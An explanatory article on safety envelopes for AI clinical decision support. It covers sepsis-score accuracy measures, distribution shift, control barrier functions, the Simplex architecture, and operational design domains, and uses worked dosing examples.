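# Safety envelopes for AI-assisted clinical decision support

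## What clinical decision support does and what a safety envelope adds

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or recommendations about diagnosis, prevention or treatment. A safety envelope is the set of limits within which such software may operate, together with monitoring that detects when the software is about to exceed them and a fallback that takes over if it does. Engineers developed the idea for aircraft and other machines whose state they can measure from moment to moment. It has become relevant to medicine as hospitals adopt tools that learn from patient records, because nobody can determine such a tool's limits by reading its code.

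*An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) traces the first computerized clinical decision support systems to the 1970s. Today such systems often run inside the electronic health record or the software doctors use to order drugs and tests, and they advise the clinician, who makes the decision.

### Three kinds of advice

Drug-interaction warnings are among the most widespread forms of decision support. When a doctor orders a drug, the software pairs it with each of the patient's other prescriptions, looks up the pairs in a curated list, and displays a warning if it finds a match. *Advancing drug-drug interactions research* notes that such systems typically do not account for the patient's age, organ function or genetics. They can also fail to account for how much of an ingredient a product contains. In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication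 CDSS alerts*, two pharmacists reviewed 647 alerts and judged 82.7% appropriate in content. The alerts they judged inappropriate included 28 warnings of potassium overload in which one of the two products (a laxative, for instance) contained hardly any potassium.

The Epic Sepsis Model is a risk score in the record software of the US company Epic Systems. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. The model recalculates a score from 0 to 100 for each patient every 15 minutes. When the score passes a cut-off that the hospital has chosen, an alert prompts staff to consider sepsis. By Epic's own count, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 in August 2025 (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*).

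Other tools recommend a treatment. In *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 149 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes to receive insulin doses from an AI system or from senior endocrinologists. Each day the AI system used the patient's record to propose doses for the next 24 hours, and a physician reviewed them on the morning round. Over five days, patients in the AI group spent 76.4% of the time in the target glucose range, compared with 73.6% in the endocrinologist group, which met the trial's criterion for non-inferiority.

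### Written rules and learned models

The drug warning follows a rule that people wrote. *Impact of an Alert-Based Inpatient Clinical Decision Support Tool* gives a complete example. If a clinician orders a drug from a list of those that can disturb the heart's rhythm, and an earlier electrocardiogram showed a corrected QT interval (a measure of the heart's electrical recovery time) of 500 milliseconds or more, the system interrupts the order and requires a response. A pharmacist can read this rule, see which patients it covers, and dispute the 500-millisecond threshold.

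The sepsis score and the insulin adviser come from learned models. Developers fit a model to past records, and the fitting procedure determines how the inputs combine. Version 2 of the Epic model is an ensemble of decision trees with 66 inputs. It may well outperform any rule a committee could write, but it does not include the conditions under which it should be used. It returns a number for any record with the right fields, even if the patient resembles no one in the training data. Sutton and colleagues wrote in 2020 that learned systems were not yet widely used, but this is no longer true of sepsis.

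### How accuracy is measured

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran version 2 of the Epic model silently, without showing staff the scores, over 31,951 hospital stays in and around Boston. They counted a score of 25 or more as an alert. Scaled down to 1,000 patients and rounded, their result looks like this:

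| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 20 | 120 | 140 |
| No alert | 13 | 847 | 860 |
| Total | 33 | 967 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags, here 20 of 33, or 62% before rounding. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag, here 847 of 967, or 87.6%. Positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, was 14.5%, or about six false alerts for every true one. Negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who are free of the condition, was 98.5%, only 1.8 percentage points above the 96.7% that a tool would score if it never raised an alert.

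The positive predictive value is low mainly because sepsis is uncommon. The dependence on prevalence (the share of patients who have the condition) is exact:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

With the same sensitivity and specificity but a prevalence of 10%, the positive predictive value would rise to about 36%. In practice, sensitivity and specificity also vary between groups of patients. Among patients over 69 in the Boston data, sepsis was twice as common as average, but the positive predictive value fell slightly, to 13.7%, because specificity dropped to 67.8%. Among those under 34, the model missed nearly two thirds of sepsis cases.

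All four measures depend on the cut-off, but the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect ranking. In Boston it was 0.86 when each hospital stay counted once, by its highest relevant score. When Tuttle and colleagues instead checked whether sepsis followed each hourly prediction within eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and the positive predictive value to about 4%. The second way of counting is closer to what a nurse experiences. The gap may be this large partly because they used a version that nobody had tuned to local patients. At four health systems that had tuned it, Wong and colleagues found prediction-level AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 with a four-hour horizon.

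Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that no AUROC value is enough to make a model useful. Their example is a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing every estimate by 100 would leave the ranking, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged, but even a woman at extremely high risk would then be advised against cancer surgery. AUROC also ignores how harmful each kind of error is. The choice of cut-off reflects that judgement, because acting at a predicted risk of *t* means accepting up to (1 − *t*)/*t* false positives for each true positive. At a cut-off of 10%, that is up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each cancer properly treated. Clinicians from different countries put the acceptable cut-off anywhere from 5% to 40%.

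Calibration is the agreement between predicted and observed risk. If a model is well calibrated, about 10 of every 100 patients it gives a 10% risk have the event. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British models of heart-disease risk with almost identical AUROCs, 0.771 and 0.776. At the usual 20% threshold, the first would select 110 of every 1,000 men for treatment and the second 206, because the second overestimated risk. The second was the worse guide to treatment even though its AUROC, which measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk, was slightly higher.

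### Distribution shift

All these figures describe the patients on whom they were measured. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build a model and the data it receives in use. Formally, the joint probability distribution of the inputs *x* and the outcome *y* differs between the two. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* lists new clinical protocols, the seasons, changes in behaviour and recording errors among its causes. Distribution shift can appear when a tool moves to another hospital, or gradually in the hospital where it already runs, which is usually called drift. Pinsky, Bedoya and colleagues (2024), in *Use of artificial intelligence in critical care*, warn that small shifts can substantially change clinical performance and cause unexpected harm to patients.

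The sepsis score's performance varied across the four US health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, with an AUROC from 0.82 to 0.92 and a positive predictive value from 13% to 26%. Catching 60% of sepsis cases required a cut-off of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have missed more patients than planned, with no error message. The scores were not interchangeable even though all four systems had already tuned the model on their own historical records.

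Performance also varies by department. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports an AUROC of 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. A hospital's overall AUROC can therefore change only because its mix of patients has changed. A model's output gives little sign of these differences. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, learned systems can be poor at recognising a change of context and continue to make confident errors on unfamiliar inputs.

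### The envelope, from aircraft to clinic

An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, altitudes and structural loads within which it can fly safely. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's commands pass through computers, which can enforce the envelope. If the pilot of an Airbus A320 pulls back on the stick hard enough to risk a stall, the computers stop the wing from going past the steepest safe angle to the airflow. In a Boeing 777, by contrast, the crew can override the limits by using extra force on the controls.

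Such protection has three parts: limits, such as the maximum angle to the airflow; sensors that measure that angle and the airspeed; and a fallback for when the measurements stop making sense, which is to switch to a control mode with fewer protections and leave more to the crew. Handing control back to people is safe only if they are in a position to take it. In 2009, ice probably blocked the airspeed sensors of an Air France Airbus A330 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, the stall protection stopped working, and the crew stalled the aircraft without recognising it, killing everyone on board.

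The limits of a clinical envelope define the patients, settings, inputs and outputs for which there is evidence that the tool is acceptably safe. For monitoring, Helsedirektoratet, the Norwegian Directorate of Health, suggests technical checks that the input data are complete and in the expected format, and clinical checks that compare predictions with patients' actual outcomes. Software can run the technical checks before it shows any advice, but the clinical checks have to wait until the outcomes are known. *Assured autonomy* (2025), a general engineering account, gives three options for the fallback: narrow the range of permitted actions, revert to a conservative policy, or defer to a human. Oralytics, a digital-health study described in *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025), used a fallback decision whenever its algorithm could not retrieve the data it needed.

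One weakness of the analogy is that no sensor measures sepsis directly, whereas an aircraft's sensors measure its state many times a second. Control engineers can use such measurements, with tools such as invariant sets and barrier functions, to prove that a system that starts inside its limits will stay there.

An average accuracy figure, however good, does not provide any part of a safety envelope. It combines results for 80-year-olds and 25-year-olds, so it sets no limit on which patients to score. It describes a past sample, so it stays the same when the laboratory changes its equipment, and it includes no instructions for staff when that happens.

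Choosing by AUROC can even favour the wrong tool. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems*, compared two mammography tools, both cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration, on 1,000 cases. The tool with an AUROC of 0.928 could rule out cancer in 167 women without missing a case, while the tool with an AUROC of 0.882 could do so in 290. The cut-offs came from the same cases, so these counts are probably too optimistic, and zero misses among 290 is compatible with a true miss rate of around 1%. Still, the reversal shows that ranking cases well overall and being reliable at the low-risk end of the scale are separate properties.

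### Where a limit can go

The most familiar limits are on patients and settings. The insulin trial admitted adults whose long-term blood glucose (HbA1c) was between 7% and 11%, and excluded pregnancy, severe heart, liver or kidney disease, and surgery during the stay. It took place on specialist endocrinology wards, and its results don't support using the adviser on, for example, patients taking corticosteroids. Engineers would describe such conditions as an operational design domain, the circumstances a system is designed for. These limits reduce coverage. Epic advises disregarding the sepsis score in the first hour if there is no complete blood count yet, and at Michigan that left 30% of sepsis cases without a reliable score before onset.

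A limit can also apply to the recommendation itself, whoever the patient is. The AI Clinician, a research system that suggests drug and fluid doses in sepsis, could choose only among decisions that human clinicians had made fairly often, as its developers explain in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). This rules out bizarre doses but not a common dose given to the wrong patient. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) defines four clinical hazards to check the same system against.

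A safety envelope can also be based on confidence, with the tool advising where its predictions have proved reliable and passing the rest to a clinician. Kim and colleagues set one cut-off for ruling disease in and another for ruling it out, and send every case between the two to a radiologist.

The remaining limits concern what clinicians do with the output. Greengrass (2026) argues in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* that the absence of an alert must not count as evidence that a diagnosis is absent. This rule is sensible for a score that misses 13 of 33 sepsis cases. The insulin trial required a physician to confirm every dose, and physicians adopted 752 of the adviser's 760 recommendations. Nearly all of the recommendations may have been good, or physicians may have accepted some without much scrutiny. The adoption rate alone cannot distinguish these possibilities, so it is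 weak evidence that the review worked as a safeguard.

### An unsettled term

"Safety envelope" is not a settled term in medicine, though a few authors use it. *A Safety-Governed Architecture for Adaptive Sequential Evidence Selection from Pre-Recorded Gait Data* uses it to mean declared ranges, maximum step changes and forbidden combinations for walking pace, assistance and resistance. The main test replayed recordings and moved no equipment. Much of the relevant work uses other terms. Regulators speak of intended use, machine learning researchers of safety constraints, and language model developers of guardrails. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology* calls for "operational boundaries", and clinicians interviewed for *Clinician perspectives on explainability in AI-driven closed-loop neurotechnology* wanted hard safety limits on devices that adjust brain stimulation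 automatically.

Descriptions of safety envelopes differ more in terminology than in content. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) proposes a specification card for each clinical AI tool, with entries for "operating boundary", "safety gates and fallback" and "audit and monitoring". The card for a risk-estimation tool limits its use to validated populations and sufficiently complete data. It also requires checks for inputs unlike those the tool was built on, and escalation of the case when the estimate is unstable or conflicts with the clinical picture.

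## How control engineering keeps a system inside a safe region

Listing a tool's limits on a specification card does not keep a patient within them. Control engineers prove that a machine will stay within its limits by using a mathematical description of the machine, so their proofs are only as reliable as that description.

### States, actions and the safe set

The state of a system is the set of quantities that, together with what a controller does, determine what happens next. For a car heading towards a wall, these are its speed and its distance from the wall. For a patient on an infusion, the simplest useful model has just one, the concentration of the drug in the blood. An action is whatever the controller can choose, such as a braking force or a dose. The dynamics are the rule that gives the next state from the present state *x* and the action *u*:

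x(next) = F(x, u)

Limits divide a system's states into acceptable and unacceptable ones. For example, a car must not touch a wall, and a drug's concentration must not exceed a toxic level. A state can satisfy the limits now even when a violation has become unavoidable. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, so it is still in the constraint set, the paper's term for the states that satisfy the limits now, but it is outside the safe set because braking can no longer prevent a crash.

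A set of states is safe if it is forward invariant, meaning that a system that starts in the set never leaves it under the controller in use. To find out whether any controller could achieve this, an engineer checks whether every state in the set has at least one available action that leads to a state in the set. If so, a controller that always picks such an action keeps the system in the set indefinitely, because each state it reaches also has such an action.

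Whether a system can stay inside the safe region depends on the control actions available. Brakes, for example, have a maximum force. A car 20 metres from the wall that can slow by at most 10 metres per second every second can stop in time from speeds up to 20 metres per second (the square root of 2 × 10 × 20). Above that speed, it will hit the wall even under full braking. An infusion pump is more restricted because it can add drug but cannot remove any. Once the concentration is too high, only the patient's own clearance can bring it down.

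### Within limits but already lost

Reachability analysis finds the lost states systematically, by working backwards from failure. Its main result is the backward reachable tube, which *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) defines as the states from which the system will fail within a given time under the worst possible disturbance, whatever the controller does. A disturbance is any influence the controller does not choose, such as a gust of wind. Mathematically, the problem is a game in which the controller steers away from failure, the disturbance pushes towards it, and a single violation along the way counts as a loss for the controller. With no time limit, the states outside the tube form the largest possible safe set, as *Recurrent Control Barrier Functions* (2025) explains.

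*Exact Decomposition of Adversarial Dual-Objective Value Functions* (2026) includes a medical example that models a drug's concentration in the blood and kidneys, along with the patient's cumulative exposure. A standard controller, designed to reach a therapeutic threshold without becoming toxic on the way, raises the blood concentration quickly, which later harms the kidneys. Stopping treatment at the threshold doesn't help, because drug already in the blood continues to move into the kidneys and takes them past the toxic level. The kidney reading is still acceptable when treatment stops, but no later dosing decision can prevent the harm.

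The classical method lays a grid over all possible states, and *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) notes that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At 100 grid points per variable, a model with three variables needs a million points and one with ten needs 10²⁰. The method is therefore feasible for small drug models, but not for a patient described by the 66 inputs of the Epic sepsis score. Even with a faster computer, the method would need equations for how those 66 values respond to treatment, and nobody has them.

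### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function avoids the grid, provided that someone can find a suitable formula. The formula, *h*(*x*), measures the margin to the edge of the safe set: positive inside, zero at the edge and negative outside. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the idea to the 1940s, when Nagumo showed that a system stays in such a set exactly when the margin is not shrinking at the edge. A condition that applies only at the edge is awkward to use in a controller. Forbidding the margin to shrink anywhere would be too strict, because the system could then never move closer to its limit, even from far away. The modern condition lies between the two:

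dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x))

Here α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The margin can shrink quickly when it is large, only slowly when it is small, and not at all when it is zero. If α(*h*) = *kh* for some positive constant *k*, the margin can shrink no faster than an exponential decay curve, which never reaches zero.

For a controller that acts at intervals, *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) gives the corresponding condition:

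h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) h(now), with 0 < γ ≤ 1

Under this condition, each step may use up at most a fraction γ of the remaining margin. If every state in the set has an available action that satisfies the condition, and the controller takes such an action at every step, the system never leaves the set. With γ = 1, the condition only requires the next state to stay within the limit.

An invented infusion shows the arithmetic. Suppose that the drug concentration *C* changes each hour according to

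C(next) = 0.8C + 0.5u

so that the patient clears a fifth of the drug and a dose of *u* units adds 0.5*u*. The form is realistic: *Output Corridor Impulsive Control of First-order Continuous System with Non-local Attractivity Analysis* (2026) models intravenous paracetamol with an elimination rate of 0.28 per hour, which removes about 24% in an hour. Let the limit be 10, so that *h* = 10 − *C*, and let the concentration now be 8, which leaves a margin of 2.

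With γ = 0.5, the margin an hour from now must be at least 1, so the concentration may not exceed 9. By then, 6.4 of the present 8 units will remain, so the condition is 6.4 + 0.5*u* ≤ 9, which allows a dose of up to 5.2. The limit alone requires only 6.4 + 0.5*u* ≤ 10, which allows a dose of up to 7.2.

Ames and colleagues use the condition as a filter that changes a proposed action as little as possible. If a dosing algorithm proposes 3 units, the filter leaves the dose unchanged, but if it proposes 8, the filter reduces the dose to 5.2. The filter does not depend on how the algorithm arrived at either figure, which is why the method appeals to people who work with learned models.

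Now suppose this patient clears the drug more slowly, so that 0.9*C* remains after an hour, while the filter still assumes 0.8*C*. The dose of 5.2 brings the concentration to 9.8, and the dose of 7.2 brings it to 10.8.

| Filter | Largest dose at C = 8 | Next C, clearance as assumed | Next C, slow clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare limit | 7.2 | 10.0 | 10.8 |
| Barrier, γ = 0.5 | 5.2 | 9.0 | 9.8 |
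| Barrier designed for slow clearance | 3.6 | 8.2 | 9.0 |

The barrier's extra margin absorbs the error for only an hour. When the concentration is 9.8, the filter still allows a dose of 4.12, which is predicted to bring it to 9.9 but actually brings it to 10.88. If the algorithm keeps requesting the largest permitted dose, the concentration climbs towards 12.5. Under the bare limit, it would settle at about 11.1. The barrier leads to a higher concentration because it allows a gradual return to the safe set, whereas the bare limit requires an immediate one. Perfect hourly measurements would not prevent either result, because the error is in the assumed clearance.

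Designing for patients with slow clearance prevents this, but it limits a patient with ordinary clearance to 3.6 units, when 5.2 would have been safe.

### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture switches between two controllers, rather than adjusting an action as a barrier filter does. One controller has high performance but nobody has been able to verify it, and the other is simple enough to trust. According to *Certified Control* (2021), the Boeing 777 uses this scheme. A complex controller flies the aircraft, while a secondary controller based on the control laws of the older 747 keeps it within the envelope of that simpler design. *S3A* (2012) notes that engineers have also applied Simplex to pacemakers.

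1. The unverified controller reads the state and proposes an action.
2. The monitor predicts the next state under that action, then simulates the trusted controller taking over from there.
3. If the whole predicted path stays within limits and ends in a region where the trusted controller can hold the system indefinitely, the switch passes the proposed action.
4. If not, the switch sends the trusted controller's action instead.

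The system therefore enters a new state only after the monitor has confirmed that the trusted controller could keep it safe from there, so a working fallback exists however bad the next proposal is. The monitor also doesn't need the grid, because it checks one path from one state, whereas reachability analysis maps every state in advance. In the infusion example, the trusted controller could stop the drug, and the monitor would pass any dose up to 7.2.

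*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares a system with a main controller and a trusted backup to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. It describes the logic for switching between the controllers as the hardest part to design. The backup does not always have to be simple. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues proved that even an unverified backup can be used if the system checks its plans while running. If a new plan fails the check, the system can follow the last one that passed.

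Run-time assurance is the general name for barrier filters, Simplex and similar methods. Hobbs and colleagues describe an example from May 2016, when a student pilot blacked out in a tight turn over Arizona. His F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The aircraft's automatic ground collision avoidance system then rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

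In that aircraft, the human was the unverified controller and the machine had final control. In clinical decision support, the software usually makes a recommendation and a clinician makes the final decision, which no automatic system can override.

### The assumptions, tested on a patient

The guarantees depend on known dynamics, a measured state, bounded disturbances, an actuator that follows the controller's commands, a working fallback, and correct limits.

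Patients like the slow-clearing one, for whom the model's dynamics are wrong, are common. *Synthetic biomedical data generation in support of In Silico Clinical Trials* notes that standard infusion pumps for the anaesthetic propofol rely on population-average models, although responses vary widely between patients and within the same patient.

One approach is to prove safety for a whole range of patients. *Vancomycert* (2026) presents a machine-checked proof that a learned controller for vancomycin, an antibiotic, will not overdose a patient, however many doses it gives. The proof covers adults aged 18 to 89 who weigh 50 to 100 kg, with a temperature of 36.5 to 40 °C and a white-cell count between 7.5 and 20 thousand per microlitre. It models the body as a single compartment from which the drug decays exponentially. The controller's inputs do not include kidney function, although the kidneys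 clear most vancomycin. The proof guarantees safety for a real patient only if that patient's body behaves as the model assumes, which has not been proved.

Yousefi, van Heusden and colleagues (2018), in *Reducing Conservatism in Model-Invariant Safety-Preserving Control of Propofol Anesthesia Using Falsification*, measured how a cautious safety system can interfere with anaesthesia. Propofol lowers blood pressure, and they wanted to guarantee that it would never fall by more than half. They simulated nine at-risk patients using models built from clinical data. All nine reached adequate anaesthesia when the safety system used each patient's own model, but most could not complete the induction of anaesthesia when the system had to be safe for every model in the set.

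Yousefi and colleagues then let the system discard any model whose prediction differed from the measured blood pressure by more than 17%, the largest error they had found in the original patients. All nine completed induction again. This is probably the most promising idea here for medicine, because the system begins cautiously and relaxes only as the patient's own data rule out the dangerous possibilities. But the guarantee holds only if the patient matches a model in the set. The simulation was set up so that every patient did, and they concede that this may not be realistic.

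Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, infer a system's dynamics from its recent behaviour and add a statistical margin. They note that barrier functions typically need either a model or firm bounds on the hidden parameters. Their method gives a weaker guarantee, because it limits the long-run average rate of safety violations, whereas a barrier function rules violations out. A limit on the average may be acceptable for a simulated robot that can be restarted after a failure, but a single overdose can do a patient irreversible harm.

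The state is also rarely measured in medicine. Even in the operating theatre, Yousefi and colleagues had to predict propofol concentrations because anaesthetists cannot measure them. In 2018 they knew of no method that handled noisy measurements and an uncertain model together, so their controller used the worst blood pressure that any remaining model predicted. In the infusion example, a reading of 8 when the true concentration is 9 is as harmful in the first hour as slow clearance, because a dose of 5.2 raises the concentration to 9.8. An accurate laboratory result can mislead in the same way if the sample was taken three hours ago.

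If a disturbance has a known maximum, it weakens the guarantee gradually. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows that the system then stays within a somewhat larger version of the safe set. For example, if an unmodelled influence can add up to 0.5 to the concentration each hour, the filter with γ = 0.5 keeps the concentration below 11 instead of 10. An engineer can restore the original limit by programming the filter with 9. However, somebody has to state the maximum disturbance, and nobody can honestly do that for a patient whose kidneys may fail overnight or who may start a second drug that blocks clearance. Past records can provide a maximum that holds for 99% of patients, but the resulting guarantee covers only those patients.

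Decision support breaks, by design, the assumption that the actuator carries out every command, as a pump does when it delivers a dose. A clinician may give the recommended dose, change it, postpone it or refuse it. *A comparison of propofol-to-BIS post-operative intensive care sedation* also describes clinicians adjusting a drug as a closed control loop, but one with irregular and intermittent actions. Timing alone can defeat the filter. If a nurse gives one dose of 5.2 late and a second on schedule, so that both fall within the same hour, the concentration goes from 8 to 11.6, although each dose followed a recommendation that was safe when the software made it. Physicians in the insulin trial departed from only a handful of recommendations, but a proof that assumes every recommendation is followed does not cover those cases.

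Requiring the clinician to follow the system's recommendations would restore the assumption that they are carried out, but it could easily make the patient less safe. The clinician may know that the patient's kidneys are failing when the model does not account for it. An override can then be the only thing that prevents an overdose, but the equations have no term for it.

Engineers like to choose a fallback state in which a system can remain indefinitely. Hobbs and colleagues mention cars that stop and aircraft that circle. Patients seldom have an equivalent. Stopping the infusion keeps the concentration below 10, but a patient under anaesthesia may wake up and a patient with sepsis will get worse. Choosing a fallback is therefore as much a clinical question as a technical one. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) also stresses that Simplex's guarantee holds only if the monitor and the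 trusted controller run in every control cycle, so a clinician with other patients cannot fill either role.

Finally, the limits may be wrong for an individual patient. *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (2024) tried fixed maximum doses for two sepsis treatments and found them unsuitable, partly because they don't account for what each patient can tolerate. The right maximum may be zero for someone who cannot tolerate vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, so a filter that correctly enforces the general maximum could still harm that patient.

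### What survives as proof

Proofs about the software itself remain valid in clinical decision support. An engineer can prove that the infusion filter never displays a dose above 5.2 when the recorded concentration is 8, whatever the learned model proposes. This holds for every patient and clinician because the software fully controls the displayed dose. Shields for insulin advice can offer guarantees of this type. These guarantees rule out some gross errors, but they don't establish that the displayed dose suits the patient.

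Proofs about the patient carry over only as conditional statements, and they are most credible where a machine both measures the relevant quantity and delivers the drug. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a suitable form for such statements, though it was written about language-model agents. Each part of a system guarantees a property with a stated probability, provided that its assumptions hold. If the system leaves its operational design domain, every guarantee that depends on that domain is void. For the infusion, the assumptions would cover the clearance rate, the age of the blood sample and whether the clinician gave the dose as written. If each of the three held in 99% of cases in which the previous ones held, all three would hold in about 97% of cases. The 99% figure would have to come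 from data on real patients.

The rest of the approach carries over as design patterns. A developer can keep the safety check separate from the learned model, intervene before the limit with room for error, and make sure a fallback is available before anyone relies on the tool. *Assured autonomy* adds the organisational rule that a system should gain autonomy only when each safety requirement has a measurable signal, an action fixed in advance and a named owner for escalation. A hospital could already apply all of this to a sepsis score, but it would have no mathematical proof that patients were safer as a result, so it would have to measure whether they were.

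If a simple controller meets the requirements, Hobbs and colleagues advise using it without run-time assurance, which adds cost, complexity and components that can fail. In a hospital, the simple controller may be a dosing rule that a pharmacist can read.

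## Limiting the patients and settings in which a tool runs

The vancomycin proof only covers body weights up to 100 kg, so it does not apply to a patient who weighs 110 kg. For tools that have test results instead of a proof, an operational design domain sets similar limits. This is a written description of the conditions a system is designed for, and it should include only conditions in which the tool has been tested.

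### From roads to wards

The idea of limiting where a tool runs comes from automated driving. *Towards the definition of metrics for the assessment of operational design domains* (Kaiser, Weber and colleagues, 2023) describes an operational design domain as the roads and environmental conditions in which a driving function is safe to operate. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) divides a domain into two layers. The first lists the permitted range of each parameter, such as a car's speed, and the second describes how parameters constrain each other. For example, the tightest turn a car can make depends on its speed. Medicine has many such dependencies. A level of creatinine (a blood marker of kidney function) that is normal for a muscular man of 30 can mean kidney disease in a frail woman of 85, and separate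 ranges for age and creatinine would miss this.

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) extended the idea to AI in general. Khlaaf argues that most audits test a system's general properties without considering where people will use it, which leaves too many possible uses to assess the risks. A stated domain outlines the safety envelope, so assessors can look for hazards under specific conditions.

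In medicine it is hard to decide how much a description of a tool's operating environment should include. The University of York's *Defining the operating environment* contrasts a narrow and a wide description of a breast-screening algorithm. The narrow description gives mammograms as the input and a likelihood of cancer as the output. It fails when a hospital in another country adopts the algorithm and performance drops. The wide description covers the whole clinical system, including the staff and the other software they use. It is much harder to write, but the sepsis scores discussed below went wrong in ways that only a wide description would cover.

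A clinical domain should list at least the patients, the care setting, the equipment, the data sources and their timing, the users, and local treatment practice. *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model* (2026) adds the health condition, for which it uses 1,918 diagnostic codes, and requires a separate evaluation for each condition a developer claims to cover. *From principles to practice* adds technical entries such as the predicted event, how far ahead the model predicts it, and the model version. A manufacturer's statement of intended use, a legal category, includes some of the same information, but only the hospital can fill in the local entries.

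Limits on where a tool runs should account for local treatment practice, because many of the tool's inputs record what clinicians chose to do. If one hospital orders blood cultures for every fever and another orders them only when staff are worried, the same order is much stronger evidence of sepsis in the second hospital.

Here is an illustrative draft for version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model. Epic did not write it, and the figures come from Wong and colleagues, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* and Tuttle and colleagues.

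| Entry | Draft limit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Adults, excluding obstetric admissions | One evaluation had a single sepsis case among 1,397 obstetric admissions |
| Care setting | Emergency department and ordinary wards | AUROC was only 0.76 in intensive care |
| Equipment | Analysers and monitors whose results reach the correct input fields | A new analyser may report in different units |
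| Data and timing | No score in the first hour without a complete blood count | Epic found early scores too variable |
| Users | Staff trained not to read a low score as ruling out sepsis | The score missed 38% of cases in Boston |
| Local practice | Same policy on cultures and antibiotics as during local testing | These orders help define who counts as a sepsis case |
| Version and cut-off | Locally trained version 2, with a cut-off chosen on site | The cut-off for 60% sensitivity ranged from 14 to 37 |

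Excluding intensive care means the score does not run for some of the patients at highest risk, though staff also watch those patients most closely. A hospital could reasonably choose to include intensive care after testing the score in its own unit.

### Checking each patient against the domain

Software can enforce some of these limits with eligibility rules that check the patient's age, ward and type of admission before it displays a score. These rules are easy to audit, but they depend on the record being up to date. If a clerk enters a transfer to intensive care two hours late, a tool not meant for intensive care will display its score for two hours too long.

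Missing values also need a rule, because Version 2 produces a score even when inputs are absent. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes an evaluation at Mass General Brigham in which the software treated an empty oxygen field as room air and left other gaps unfilled. The room-air rule is sensible if nurses record oxygen only when they give it. But if the link to the ventilators fails, the rule makes a ventilated patient look like one breathing unaided. A check for a sudden rise in missing inputs across the ward would catch this, but a check on one patient might not.

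A range check rejects implausible values, such as a temperature of 98.6 in a field that expects degrees Celsius. Its limits should reflect what is physically possible, because limits based on typical values would switch the score off for the sickest patients.

Some inputs are plausible one at a time but not together. A height of 195 cm and a weight of 45 kg would each pass a range check, yet the combination is probably a typing error. Out-of-distribution detection looks for inputs unlike those in the training data, and one simple method measures distance. The distance between a new patient *x* and a known patient *xᵢ* is

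d(x, xᵢ) = √ Σₖ ((xₖ − xᵢₖ) / sₖ)²

where *k* runs over the inputs and *sₖ* is a typical spread for input *k*, so that centimetres and kilograms become comparable. The patient's score *D*(*x*) is the distance to the fifth-nearest known patient. Suppose that this neighbour is 185 cm tall and weighs 60 kg, and that the spreads are 10 cm and 15 kg. Then *D* = √(1 + 1), or about 1.4.

To set the threshold, a developer can set aside 999 patients who belong in the domain, calculate *D* for each, and use the 50th largest value. A new patient from the same population then has at most a 5% chance of exceeding it, because the new patient is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ordering, and only 50 of those places lie above the threshold. Christensen and colleagues apply this rule to a related score. The rule works for any distribution of the data, but the new patient must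 come from the same population as the 999.

### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

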